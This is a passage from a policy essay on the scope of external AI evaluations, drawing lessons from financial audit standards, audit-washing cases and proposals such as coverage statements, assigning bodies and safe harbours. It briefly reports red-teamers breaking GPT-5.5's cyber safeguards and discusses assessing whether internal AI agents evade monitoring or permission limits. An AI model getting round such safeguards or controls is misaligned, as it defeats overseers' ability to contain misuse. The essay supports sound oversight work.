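Several details of the American standard would transfer well to AI. The auditor must describe the scope of the work, and the client may not do it in a note to the accounts. In AI, the developer usually writes the description that most people read. An auditor who states an exception must also say what could be wrong with the accounts, because mentioning only the restriction doesn't tell readers why it matters. For GPT-5.5, the statement "UK AISI could not verify the final configuration" would need an added warning that the released safeguards might still contain a serious weakness. Missing records can also count as a scope limitation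 if the evidence once existed but the company's policy on keeping records made it unavailable. A developer that deletes saved versions of a model before an evaluator arrives creates the same problem.

The PCAOB distinguishes a scope limitation from a limited reporting objective. An auditor may agree to report only on a company's balance sheet, and this is not a scope limitation as long as nobody restricts that work. SecureBio's assignment to test biology is limited in the same way, which is fine. But its shortened test of Astra was much closer to a scope limitation. A coverage table shows a gap in both cases, so the developer should say whether it never asked for the work or something prevented the evaluator from finishing it.

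Companies that store or process other firms' data often commission a SOC 2 report, in which an accountancy firm examines their controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes five categories of criteria for these reports: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add the others, so it can have a clean report even if no one examined how it handles privacy. Customers can easily see which categories a report leaves out because the five are the same for every company, but AI has no equivalent set of categories that all developers use.

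ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, lets a company choose what to have certified, from a single office to the whole company. The certificate states that scope. The company must also write a Statement of Applicability, which lists the security controls it uses and explains why it left out any of the 93 in the standard's annex. Those explanations make the statement closer than the certificate to what a reader of a system card needs, but customers often see only the certificate.

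Sustainability reports are probably the closest comparison, since companies have often had them checked voluntarily and have chosen which parts to include. The IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Guidance on Applying ISAE 3000 (Revised)* warns that the scope a company proposes can be biased as a result. ISAE 3000 is the main international standard for checking information other than historical accounts. The guidance describes a mining company that wants to leave a new copper mine in a fragile ecosystem out of its report, arguing that the mine is tiny compared with its other operations. The accountant decides that the omission could mislead readers and would turn down the job unless the company included the mine.

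According to Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *The New Rational Purpose Requirement*, accountants could previously accept whatever scope management chose, provided that they stated it clearly in their report. Many were uncomfortable with this but feared losing clients to less scrupulous competitors. The revised standard is stricter and requires them to consider which aspects the company has excluded and why. It took effect in December 2015, but the article, first published in 2019, reports that accountants around the world had not changed their practices as expected. The IAASB still permits a narrow scope if it has a "rational purpose", for example when a company has reliable data for only part of its report. A company can also widen the scope each year or rotate through the topics, although this makes it harder for readers to compare one year with the next.

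An AI evaluator could apply the same test before accepting an assignment by asking the developer which domains it left out and why. The evaluator could decline if the answer suggested that the developer chose the domains for their likely results. Like the accountants, it might then lose the work to a less careful competitor.

### Where the comparison fails

Accounting rules define what a complete set of accounts contains, so an auditor can tell when something is missing. There is no agreed list of the risk domains a complete AI evaluation would cover. An evaluator can report that a developer restricted its biology tests, but it has no standard to cite if the developer never considered manipulation.

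The figures in a company's accounts also have to be consistent with each other, so evidence about one helps an auditor check another. If sales rise while production falls, for example, the auditor knows to ask about stock levels. By contrast, a biology evaluation that finds no problems is very little evidence about whether the same model manipulates its users, so an untested domain is a bigger gap than an unchecked line in the accounts.

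People want to know how an AI model will behave next month, whereas financial accounts mostly describe a period that has ended. Brundage and colleagues point out that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and that the finding lapse when those assumptions no longer hold.

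Financial audits and AI evaluations differ most in what happens when the auditor refuses to give an opinion. A listed American company whose auditor disclaims generally can't meet its filing obligations, so it has a strong reason to remove the restriction that prevented an opinion. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 even though Apollo had declined to give a formal assessment of it. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* notes that financial auditors can also face claims from investors if they miss a misstatement. It traces how these rules accumulated, largely after disasters such as the 1929 stock market crash and the Enron scandal. AI evaluators have been working for only a few years, and no comparable law applies to them.

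Under the IAASB's standard, an auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole can't give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report, because the two would contradict each other. A similar rule for AI evaluators would do harm. None of them can currently give an opinion on a whole model, so the rule would stop SecureBio from publishing a clean biology result. A better rule would let evaluators report on single domains but require them to say that they have no opinion on the rest.

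### When a narrow scope becomes audit-washing

The German Marshall Fund uses "audit-washing" to describe a company boasting of an independent audit that was not truly independent or was "otherwise inadequate". The term is modelled on "greenwashing", in which a company takes trivial steps to appear environmentally responsible. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) similarly criticise "safety-washing" in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*. They think a company's internal audits can easily become safety-washing, and that external audits are better but need credible standards.

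The best-known case is HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants. It commissioned an audit from the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA). The audit covered only HireVue's pre-built assessments for campus and early-career hires, according to the title page of ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020). According to the German Marshall Fund, HireVue marketed its product as having passed a civil rights audit, and critics then questioned the audit's scope and the auditors' independence. People had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to read the report on HireVue's website.

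HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied that the company had mischaracterised the results, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. But he, ORCAA and one of the company's critics agreed that the industry needed to change. Ryan Carrier, who runs an organisation that offers certification in AI auditing, said in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) that without common standards, reports like HireVue's were not audits but "a consulting gig". ORCAA had stated the audit's scope accurately. The dispute was over how HireVue described the audit to people who hadn't read the report.

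The phrase "otherwise inadequate" is broad enough to include almost any audit with a narrow scope. Facebook's civil rights audit, for example, covered only the United States, while critics were also examining the company's record abroad. The auditors published harsh findings, and the German Marshall Fund accepts that they showed the necessary independence, but it still uses the audit to illustrate the risk of audit-washing because the audit lacked an agreed standard and enforcement. Those are real weaknesses, but it seems wrong to call an audit a whitewash when it embarrassed the company that paid for it. The term "audit-washing" is more useful for describing the gap between what a review covered and what the company claims for it.

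By that definition, an evaluation with a narrow but fully disclosed scope is not audit-washing. A developer that writes "SecureBio tested biological capabilities, and no outsider tested anything else" has not misled anyone. Calling this audit-washing would discourage specialists from doing useful work on one risk.

But "fully disclosed" has to mean that the developer explains how it chose the domains it tested, as well as listing them. In the invented example, a developer that tested its three safest domains and one that tested its three riskiest could publish identical lists. If the first developer disclosed that it had picked the domains where it expected clean results, it would avoid the charge of audit-washing, but its tests would still have removed only 7% of the risk. An evaluator that applied the accountants' rational purpose test would probably have turned the job down.

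The disclosure also has to appear where people will see it. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. That was honest, but many people who saw "independent" in coverage of the announcement will not have read the footnote. HireVue's non-disclosure agreement was a much greater obstacle to learning the scope. If a headline makes a broad claim and only a footnote or a restricted report corrects it, the company is audit-washing even though it has technically disclosed the scope.

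An audit can create a false impression even when the law sets its scope. New York City requires companies that use automated hiring tools to commission independent bias audits. Gerchick et al. (2025) studied 116 of these audits and noted that even some of the auditors do not regard them as holistic evaluations of the tools. An employer can accurately say that its tool has had the audit required by the city, but that audit does not justify calling the tool "independently verified as fair".

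The same work can also satisfy one promise and fall short of another. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's four agreements of November 2026 plausibly meet its commitments under the White House Accord, but he argues that they do not meet Sam Altman's September pledge to have embedded evaluators with the access of an employee. OpenAI linked the agreements only to the accord. It published the terms, so this isn't audit-washing, but a reader has to know which promise the company is measuring itself against.

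### A model coverage statement

A developer can avoid most of these problems with a short statement in the system card. The example below is invented, including the developer, evaluators and model.

| Part | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and dates | Model A, launch candidate 3. Outsiders tested it from 2 to 27 February, and the developer released it on 9 March. |
| Domains considered | Biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, harm to vulnerable users, bias |
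| Outside tests | Biological weapons: Evaluator P (capability and safeguards). Cyberattack: Evaluator Q (capability and safeguards). Loss of control: Evaluator R (tendencies). |
| Reason for selection | The developer ranked all eight domains in December, before contacting evaluators, and these three came top. The ranking is in an appendix. |
| Domains without an outside test | Chemical weapons: no qualified evaluator answered a call that opened on 5 January. The other four: the developer relied on its own tests. |
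| Work that evaluators could not finish | Evaluator Q found a way round the cyber filters. The developer changed them on 26 February, too late for a retest, so the released filters may still have a serious weakness. |
| Other results | Evaluators P and R found no serious problem within their scope. |
| Who decided | The developer chose the domains. Each evaluator wrote the entries about its own work. |
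| Valid until | The developer changes the model, its tools or its safeguards |
| What this supports | Outsiders tested the three domains that the developer ranked as most dangerous. No outsider judged the model safe as a whole. |

The entries on the reason for selection and the domains without an outside test are the most important, because system cards rarely include them. Writing the ranking first makes it harder for the developer to invent a justification afterwards. Readers may still disagree with the ranking, but they can see what it is. The entry for chemical weapons also makes clear whether the developer failed to find an outside evaluator or chose not to use one.

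Evaluators should write their own entries, as financial auditors describe their own scope, because an evaluator knows what it did not examine and has less reason than the developer to leave it out. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that audit reports follow a standard structure and state their level of assurance. Adding the level of assurance would be useful once evaluators share a scale for it. Until then, the statement could include how far each evaluator relied on information from the developer.

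A public list of weaknesses could help attackers, which is a fair reason for a developer to withhold the technical details of an unfixed flaw. The developer could give those details to a government institute and publish only that a weakness may remain. Concern about attackers is a poor reason to hide which domains nobody tested, since attackers can probe a public model themselves and customers need to know what they are relying on.

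The last row of the statement is short enough to quote in full in a press release. If the developer has room for only one phrase, it could use "externally tested for biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control", which is a few words longer than "externally evaluated" but much harder to misread.

### Questions for checking a claim

A reader who finds a claim without a coverage statement can ask the questions in the table below. The right-hand column applies them to OpenAI's claim about GPT-5.5's protections against cyber misuse. According to Transformer, OpenAI said external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the final launch version "blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks". UK AISI, which had broken an earlier version's safeguards, could not check this claim.

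| Question | Answer for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards |
|---|---|
| Who ran the test? | OpenAI's own external red-teaming campaigns. The claim does not name the testers. |
| What did they test? | Safeguards against cyber misuse, which is one cell of the coverage table |
| Which version did they test? | The final launch version. UK AISI's attack worked on an earlier one. |
| What counted as a pass? | Blocking the jailbreaks that someone had verified and rated as high-severity |
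| Who chose the scope? | OpenAI ran the campaigns. It also supplied the malicious requests for UK AISI's test. |
| What could evaluators not finish? | UK AISI's check of the final version |
| Who described the result? | OpenAI |

The answer about what counted as a pass deserves the closest reading, because "verified" and "high-severity" both narrow "all". A jailbreak that the testers reported but nobody confirmed would not count, and neither would one that someone rated as less serious. Blocking every known jailbreak also doesn't show that a determined expert would fail to find a new one, which was the question UK AISI was best placed to answer.

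Who ran a test is worth checking even when a heading seems to make it clear. For example, OpenAI worked with Gray Swan to run the "external" prompt-injection tests of GPT-6 Astra.

The evidence for GPT-5.5 supports a claim like this: "UK AISI found a way round the cyber safeguards. OpenAI changed them, and testers in its own external campaigns found that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. UK AISI could not confirm this." Almost all of that was public, so OpenAI can't fairly be accused of hiding the problem. But the evidence supports only the weakest of the four readings. Shortening the claim to "external testers confirmed the safeguards" would leave out what a customer most needs to know.

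## Giving others a say over scope

A developer can share part of its control over scope by letting someone else choose the risk domains, pick the evaluators, or decide when an investigation should go beyond its original assignment. The table compares five ways to do this.

| Option | Who decides | Gaps it would close | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum list | A regulator | Domains a developer leaves out | More evaluators for each release | Developers commission a thin test of every item |
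| Freedom to follow findings | The evaluator | Problems nobody anticipated | Open-ended time and computing | Evaluators stay within their own speciality |
| Overlapping remits | Usually still the developer | One evaluator's mistakes | Duplicate work by scarce staff | Everyone works on the same domain |
| Assigning body | The body | Omitted domains, and evaluators picked for their likely results | A new institution, with early notice of releases | Companies or politicians gain control of it |
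| Legal protection for uncommissioned work | Individual researchers | Harms that companies and governments neglect | Some cover for attackers posing as researchers | Results arrive after release and nobody acts |

The White House Accord of September 2026 leaves all these choices with the companies. Its six signatories agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor or evaluator assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Each company decides what it intends them to do, so an auditor could give a good report to a company that had no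 controls against manipulation. The accord does name cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but as examples of what companies should monitor.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments that differ greatly in rigour, because the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess or what independence requires. She runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules, but she is right that the accord omits these definitions. The signatories plan to agree on standards among themselves, which would make their audits easier to compare but leave the decisions to the industry.

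They also accept that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law. The federal Super Intelligence Force is due to report around the start of February 2027, based on the 120-day deadline in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its report could recommend a list of domains, but the accord doesn't commit the government to one.

### A minimum list set by a regulator

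A regulator's list of domains to test is the most direct way to fill an empty row in the coverage table, since a developer can't skip a listed domain merely because it would prefer to. The European code of practice already works this way for its signatories.

An early draft of California's SB 813 also listed risks, according to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Private bodies seeking the state's approval to certify AI models would have had to explain how they would deal with cyber and CBRN threats, "malign persuasion" and models that act autonomously or escape. If a certified model later injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Legislators dropped both the list and the presumption before passing the law.

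A list widens coverage to societal harms only if the regulator includes them. The SB 813 draft named persuasion but not bias, privacy or emotional dependence, and the government institutes have mostly favoured security risks. Brundage and colleagues propose a broader starting point, with four categories for auditors to cover:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks;
- unintended behaviour, including errors that harm users or other people;
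- information security, such as theft of a model or of users' data;
- emergent social phenomena, such as addiction to AI or help with self-harm.

The last category would bring in harm to vulnerable chatbot users, which most frameworks leave out.

Every domain on a list needs a qualified evaluator for each major release, and evaluators are scarce, so developers might commission a quick test of each domain. In the invented example, weak tests of all eight domains removed barely more risk than good tests of three. A regulator could reduce this problem by stating which of the coverage table's three questions evaluators must answer in each domain.

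It could also require a minimum level on the assurance scale that Brundage and colleagues propose. The scale runs from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, which involves continuous verification. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend that frontier developers start at AAL-1 and that the leading ones aim for AAL-2 soon.

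Requiring a higher level mainly deepens coverage. A rule that required AAL-2 only for biological weapons would leave every other row unchanged. A regulator that wants both breadth and depth has to set a list of risks and a required level.

Lists also go out of date, and developers may do only the minimum. The regulator would have to review the list regularly and give the public a way to propose additions, since the people affected by a new harm often notice it before officials do.

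### Evaluators who can follow what they find

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to follow a standard process but remain free to adjust the scope as issues emerge. They also want auditors to be able to define their own measures instead of checking the ones a developer has already selected. Auditors would then control part of the scope, although the developer might still have chosen the auditors and the initial scope.

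In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues also argue that developers should give evaluators any information they request unless there is a specific reason to refuse, and should explain each refusal to them. Under its agreement with OpenAI, by contrast, Apollo needs consent to go beyond the agreed claims and models.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why such requests matter. METR and Redwood Research found limitations in the agent records OpenAI first gave them, asked how the company had compiled the data, and requested a fuller set. An evaluator restricted to the original files would have had to work around those limitations.

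Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments cover at least three areas to begin with:

1. **Internal agent monitoring:** whether the developer would notice harmful behaviour by the AI agents it uses, and review it in time.
2. **Internal agent security controls and permissions:** what limits the developer places on those agents, and whether the agents can get round them.
3. **Model alignment:** whether models behave as intended throughout their development and use, and whether current methods for ensuring this are likely to work on more capable models.

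The paper selects these areas because they are central to the risks of a company's internal use of AI, seem feasible to assess soon, and are hard to examine without an employee's access. This is a sensible use of embedded evaluators, since only an insider can inspect the company's monitoring, while anyone with a customer account can test a chatbot for bias. But all three areas belong mainly in the loss-of-control row, so a developer could adopt the whole recommendation and still have no outside test of manipulation or harm to users' mental health.

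The paper treats the three areas as a starting point and proposes later extending assessments to subjects such as the protection of model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and compliance with any future commitments to slow AI development. It also calls for evaluators to look for "unknown unknowns". This is the best argument for a flexible scope, because a fixed list can't include dangers that nobody has identified yet.

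Flexibility can be expensive. The AI-assisted analysis in the Hugging Face investigation cost about $400,000 in model usage fees. Charnock and colleagues also recommend continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter, which would occupy the same evaluators for much longer.

The larger weakness is that specialists tend to notice problems in their own field. An evaluator studying deceptive agents might come across an internal complaint about teenagers becoming dependent on a chatbot and not know how serious it is. A contract could allow the evaluator to refer such findings to a second evaluator with the right expertise, under the same confidentiality rules. Without such a clause, evaluators who are free to follow leads will mostly do deeper work in domains that outsiders already test.

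### Several evaluators with overlapping remits

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. They called on all frontier AI companies to embed evaluators, and set out five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and don't make any payment depend on their findings.
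2. Companies embed several evaluation organisations "across a range of priority risk areas", each with deep technical expertise. They also let evaluators explain where their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's staff.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak freely to the company's board and publish their findings. The company can redact only to protect critical interests such as security and privacy, and the redaction process has a time limit.
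4. Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions or reasonable choices of method. Protection includes safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits and funding that evaluators can count on after an unwelcome report.
5. Evaluators get access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, with exceptions for sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

The second condition is the most relevant to scope, but the letter doesn't list the priority areas or specify who should choose them. A developer could choose biology, cyberattack and loss of control as its priorities, embed a specialist in each, and reasonably claim to have met the condition. The signatories include Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project. They might well have disagreed about a specific list, so the open wording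 may have helped to gather support. Several signatories also work for evaluators that could get more work if companies followed the letter, including METR, SecureBio and Transluce.

A second evaluator adds most in a domain that no outsider has tested, unless a domain already tested is much riskier. Suppose one test catches 70% of the hazards in a domain. A second test there, if its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, would raise the total to 91% (1 − 0.3²), a gain of 21 percentage points. In an untested domain, the second test would catch 70% of the hazards. Testing the first domain again is therefore better only if that domain is more than about 3.3 times as risky as the untested one (0.70 divided by 0.21). If the evaluators use similar methods, they will tend to miss the same hazards, and the ratio has to be higher still.

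Biological weapons may pass this test in some comparisons, because an undiscovered hazard there could kill so many people. The case for adding a fourth or fifth evaluator in biology is weaker while nobody examines manipulation. Widening coverage requires a fair spread of evaluators across domains before any overlap.

Some overlap is still valuable because a company can't easily dismiss a problem that two unconnected teams have found. If the teams disagree, though, a developer may quote the more favourable result. The letter provides for evaluators to publish their differences, which is a good remedy if their confidentiality agreements allow it.

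### A body that assigns evaluators

Even when evaluators have overlapping remits, the developer usually selects all of them. An independent body could choose them instead, as a court might appoint an expert whom neither side has picked. The developer could then neither leave out an awkward domain nor look for an evaluator likely to give a good report. Evaluators would also have less reason to worry that harsh findings would lose them the next contract.

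Brundage and colleagues support parts of this approach. They recommend standard terms that prevent companies from "shopping for favorable auditors", and urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also think the field as a whole should cover all the important parts of a company, even if individual audits specialise. Somebody has to compare the assignments to find gaps, and an assigning body could do that.

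California has begun to regulate who does this work, but it hasn't created an assigning body. The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets up a system of designation:

1. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency develops criteria for auditors that want to become "independent verification organizations".
2. Each applicant submits its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use.
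3. The agency designates those that qualify. It also develops procedures for suspending or removing them, for example over conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity.
4. Designated organisations report every year on their methods and on changes to their funding or governance that affect their independence.

The state thus decides who is qualified, while developers decide whether to hire anyone and what to have them examine. The law lists no risk domains and doesn't require developers to use a designated organisation. The office of Senator McNerney, the law's sponsor, calls the framework voluntary. A developer can pay a designated organisation market rates if the fee doesn't depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed the standards counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This gives companies a modest reason to commission audits, but not to have their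 most troubling domains examined.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors will be able to carry out "covered" audits from 2029. These are audits of the internal controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law, so many tests of a model's abilities would probably fall outside the definition. Auditors can't review work they did for the company. They also can't assign anyone who, as the company's employee during the previous 12 months, had a significant role in the subject of the audit. The law doesn't specify who selects the auditor.

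AB 1405 improves the reporting of scope. An auditor must tell the company what the audit covered, what it did not assess within that scope, and where it lacked evidence or access. But the requirement applies only to what the auditor was hired to examine. An auditor hired to examine controls against cyberattack would have to report an unfinished cyber test but could leave out any mention of manipulation. The law requires the auditor to give the report to the company but doesn't require either of them to publish it.

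The California Senate Judiciary Committee described an earlier version of AB 1405 as preparation in case a later law required audits. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum also expects further rules (MLex, 2026). If California requires audits, it could let the Government Operations Agency assign auditors and choose which domains they examine. Illinois's SB 315 instead requires large developers to hire their own third-party auditor each year to check their compliance with the law.

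An assigning body would need early notice of unreleased models and staff who understood every domain well enough to set priorities. It could fund evaluators through a levy on developers, which would also help meet the Forum's condition on funding. The body might still serve the industry if it recruited most of its staff from a few large companies.

Political control would be just as serious a problem. Britain narrowed its institute's brief in 2025, and the United States gave CAISI a new one. If one body assigned evaluators to every developer, a change like these could end testing in a domain across the industry, whereas today one company may test what another neglects. The law could let developers and evaluators add domains to an assignment but never remove them. With that safeguard and a founding statute that named societal harms, an assigning body could widen coverage more than the other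 commissioned options could.

### Legal protection for uncommissioned evaluation

Researchers who work without a commission already choose their own subjects, and they produce most published tests of bias and offensive content. If they try to break a product's safeguards, the company might close their accounts or sue them.

Many speakers at the 2024 workshop summarised by Freedom to Tinker supported legal and technical protections for such work, known as safe harbours. A legal safe harbour protects researchers from being sued for testing in good faith. A technical one protects their access, for example by preventing a company from suspending their accounts for looking for flaws. Software security already has legal protections, established ways to report flaws, and payments for finding them.

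A company that writes its own safe harbour controls the scope and could protect only research on topics it is comfortable with, much as xAI's bug bounty excludes the model's behaviour. At the workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a system for reporting AI flaws that includes a process for resolving disputes and a scope that changes as people find new uses for AI. If people began using a chatbot sold as an office assistant for emotional support, its effects on their mental health could come within scope.

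This option is the most likely to widen coverage to societal harms, because researchers have already shown that they are willing to study those harms. It is also cheap, although a company would need a way to distinguish researchers from attackers who claim to be testing in good faith. Requiring researchers to report serious flaws privately first, and to wait a fixed period before publishing, would help the company tell them apart.

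But legal protection doesn't provide access to an unreleased model, its training data or the company's records, so it would do little to help researchers examine the labour conditions of data workers, for example. A company's promise not to sue also can't make it lawful to generate images of child abuse to test a filter. Companies may also ignore what researchers find, as the Belfer Center study suggests, so a safe harbour would be more useful if the company had to reply to serious reports by a deadline.

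### Developers' objections

**Security** is a good reason to limit who handles a model with weakened safeguards, but not to limit which subjects they examine. Charnock and colleagues argue that having evaluators work inside the company can be safer than remote testing, which may involve sending access credentials over the internet. Evaluators can use the company's devices in a secured room, as European Central Bank inspectors do at banks. Researchers the company hasn't commissioned normally use the product already on sale, so protecting them from lawsuits doesn't give them access to anything more dangerous.

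Companies also worry that evaluators in the office may learn trade secrets by overhearing conversations or seeing unrelated projects. The paper suggests supervising evaluators, logging their activity and restricting when they can join a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. With strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could in some respects be less of a risk than an employee, who may be able to move straight to a rival.

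These precautions can conflict with a flexible scope. Restricting evaluators to the approved assignment protects a company's secrets, but it also prevents the evaluators from finding problems nobody expected. It would be better to let evaluators request access to a new area and have a senior employee outside the product team decide within a few days.

External evaluation can delay a release because evaluators need help from staff who are also preparing it. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact would save time, and several evaluators can work in parallel. Missing a problem can also cause delay. OpenAI reported that the Hugging Face incident led to "great cost and delays to frontier research". The risk of such delays is a stronger reason to test for loss of control than for bias, which has not forced any comparable pause, so a company thinking only about its schedule would still neglect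 societal harms.

The objection that testers may be unqualified is strongest against a long mandatory list. At the 2024 workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said there was no clear framework for determining which evaluators were trustworthy in which areas. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature" for a similar reason, warning that a register without clear standards would encourage audits of questionable quality.

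SB 813 partly answers this by requiring the state to develop criteria for expertise and independence. But it doesn't require the agency to specify which domains an organisation is competent in, and a firm that understands cybersecurity may know nothing about virology or adolescent psychology. The agency could designate organisations separately for each domain, which would help developers find evaluators and show which domains had none.

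Finally, inviting scrutiny may expose a company to legal risk. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. They suggest agreeing in advance on how to handle such demands, and mention that a contract could let a developer withdraw before publication. Such a clause would harm readers, because a company could use it to withhold the finding they most needed. If a developer insists on one, the coverage table should at least record that the company withdrew.

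The legal risk also falls unfairly on developers that volunteer, while those that refuse scrutiny avoid it. This is a strong argument for requiring every large developer to cover a minimum list of risks, with protection for evaluators in the same law. Developers can publish a safe harbour, let evaluators refer discoveries to one another, or assign the next evaluator a risk that no one has examined without waiting for legislation.
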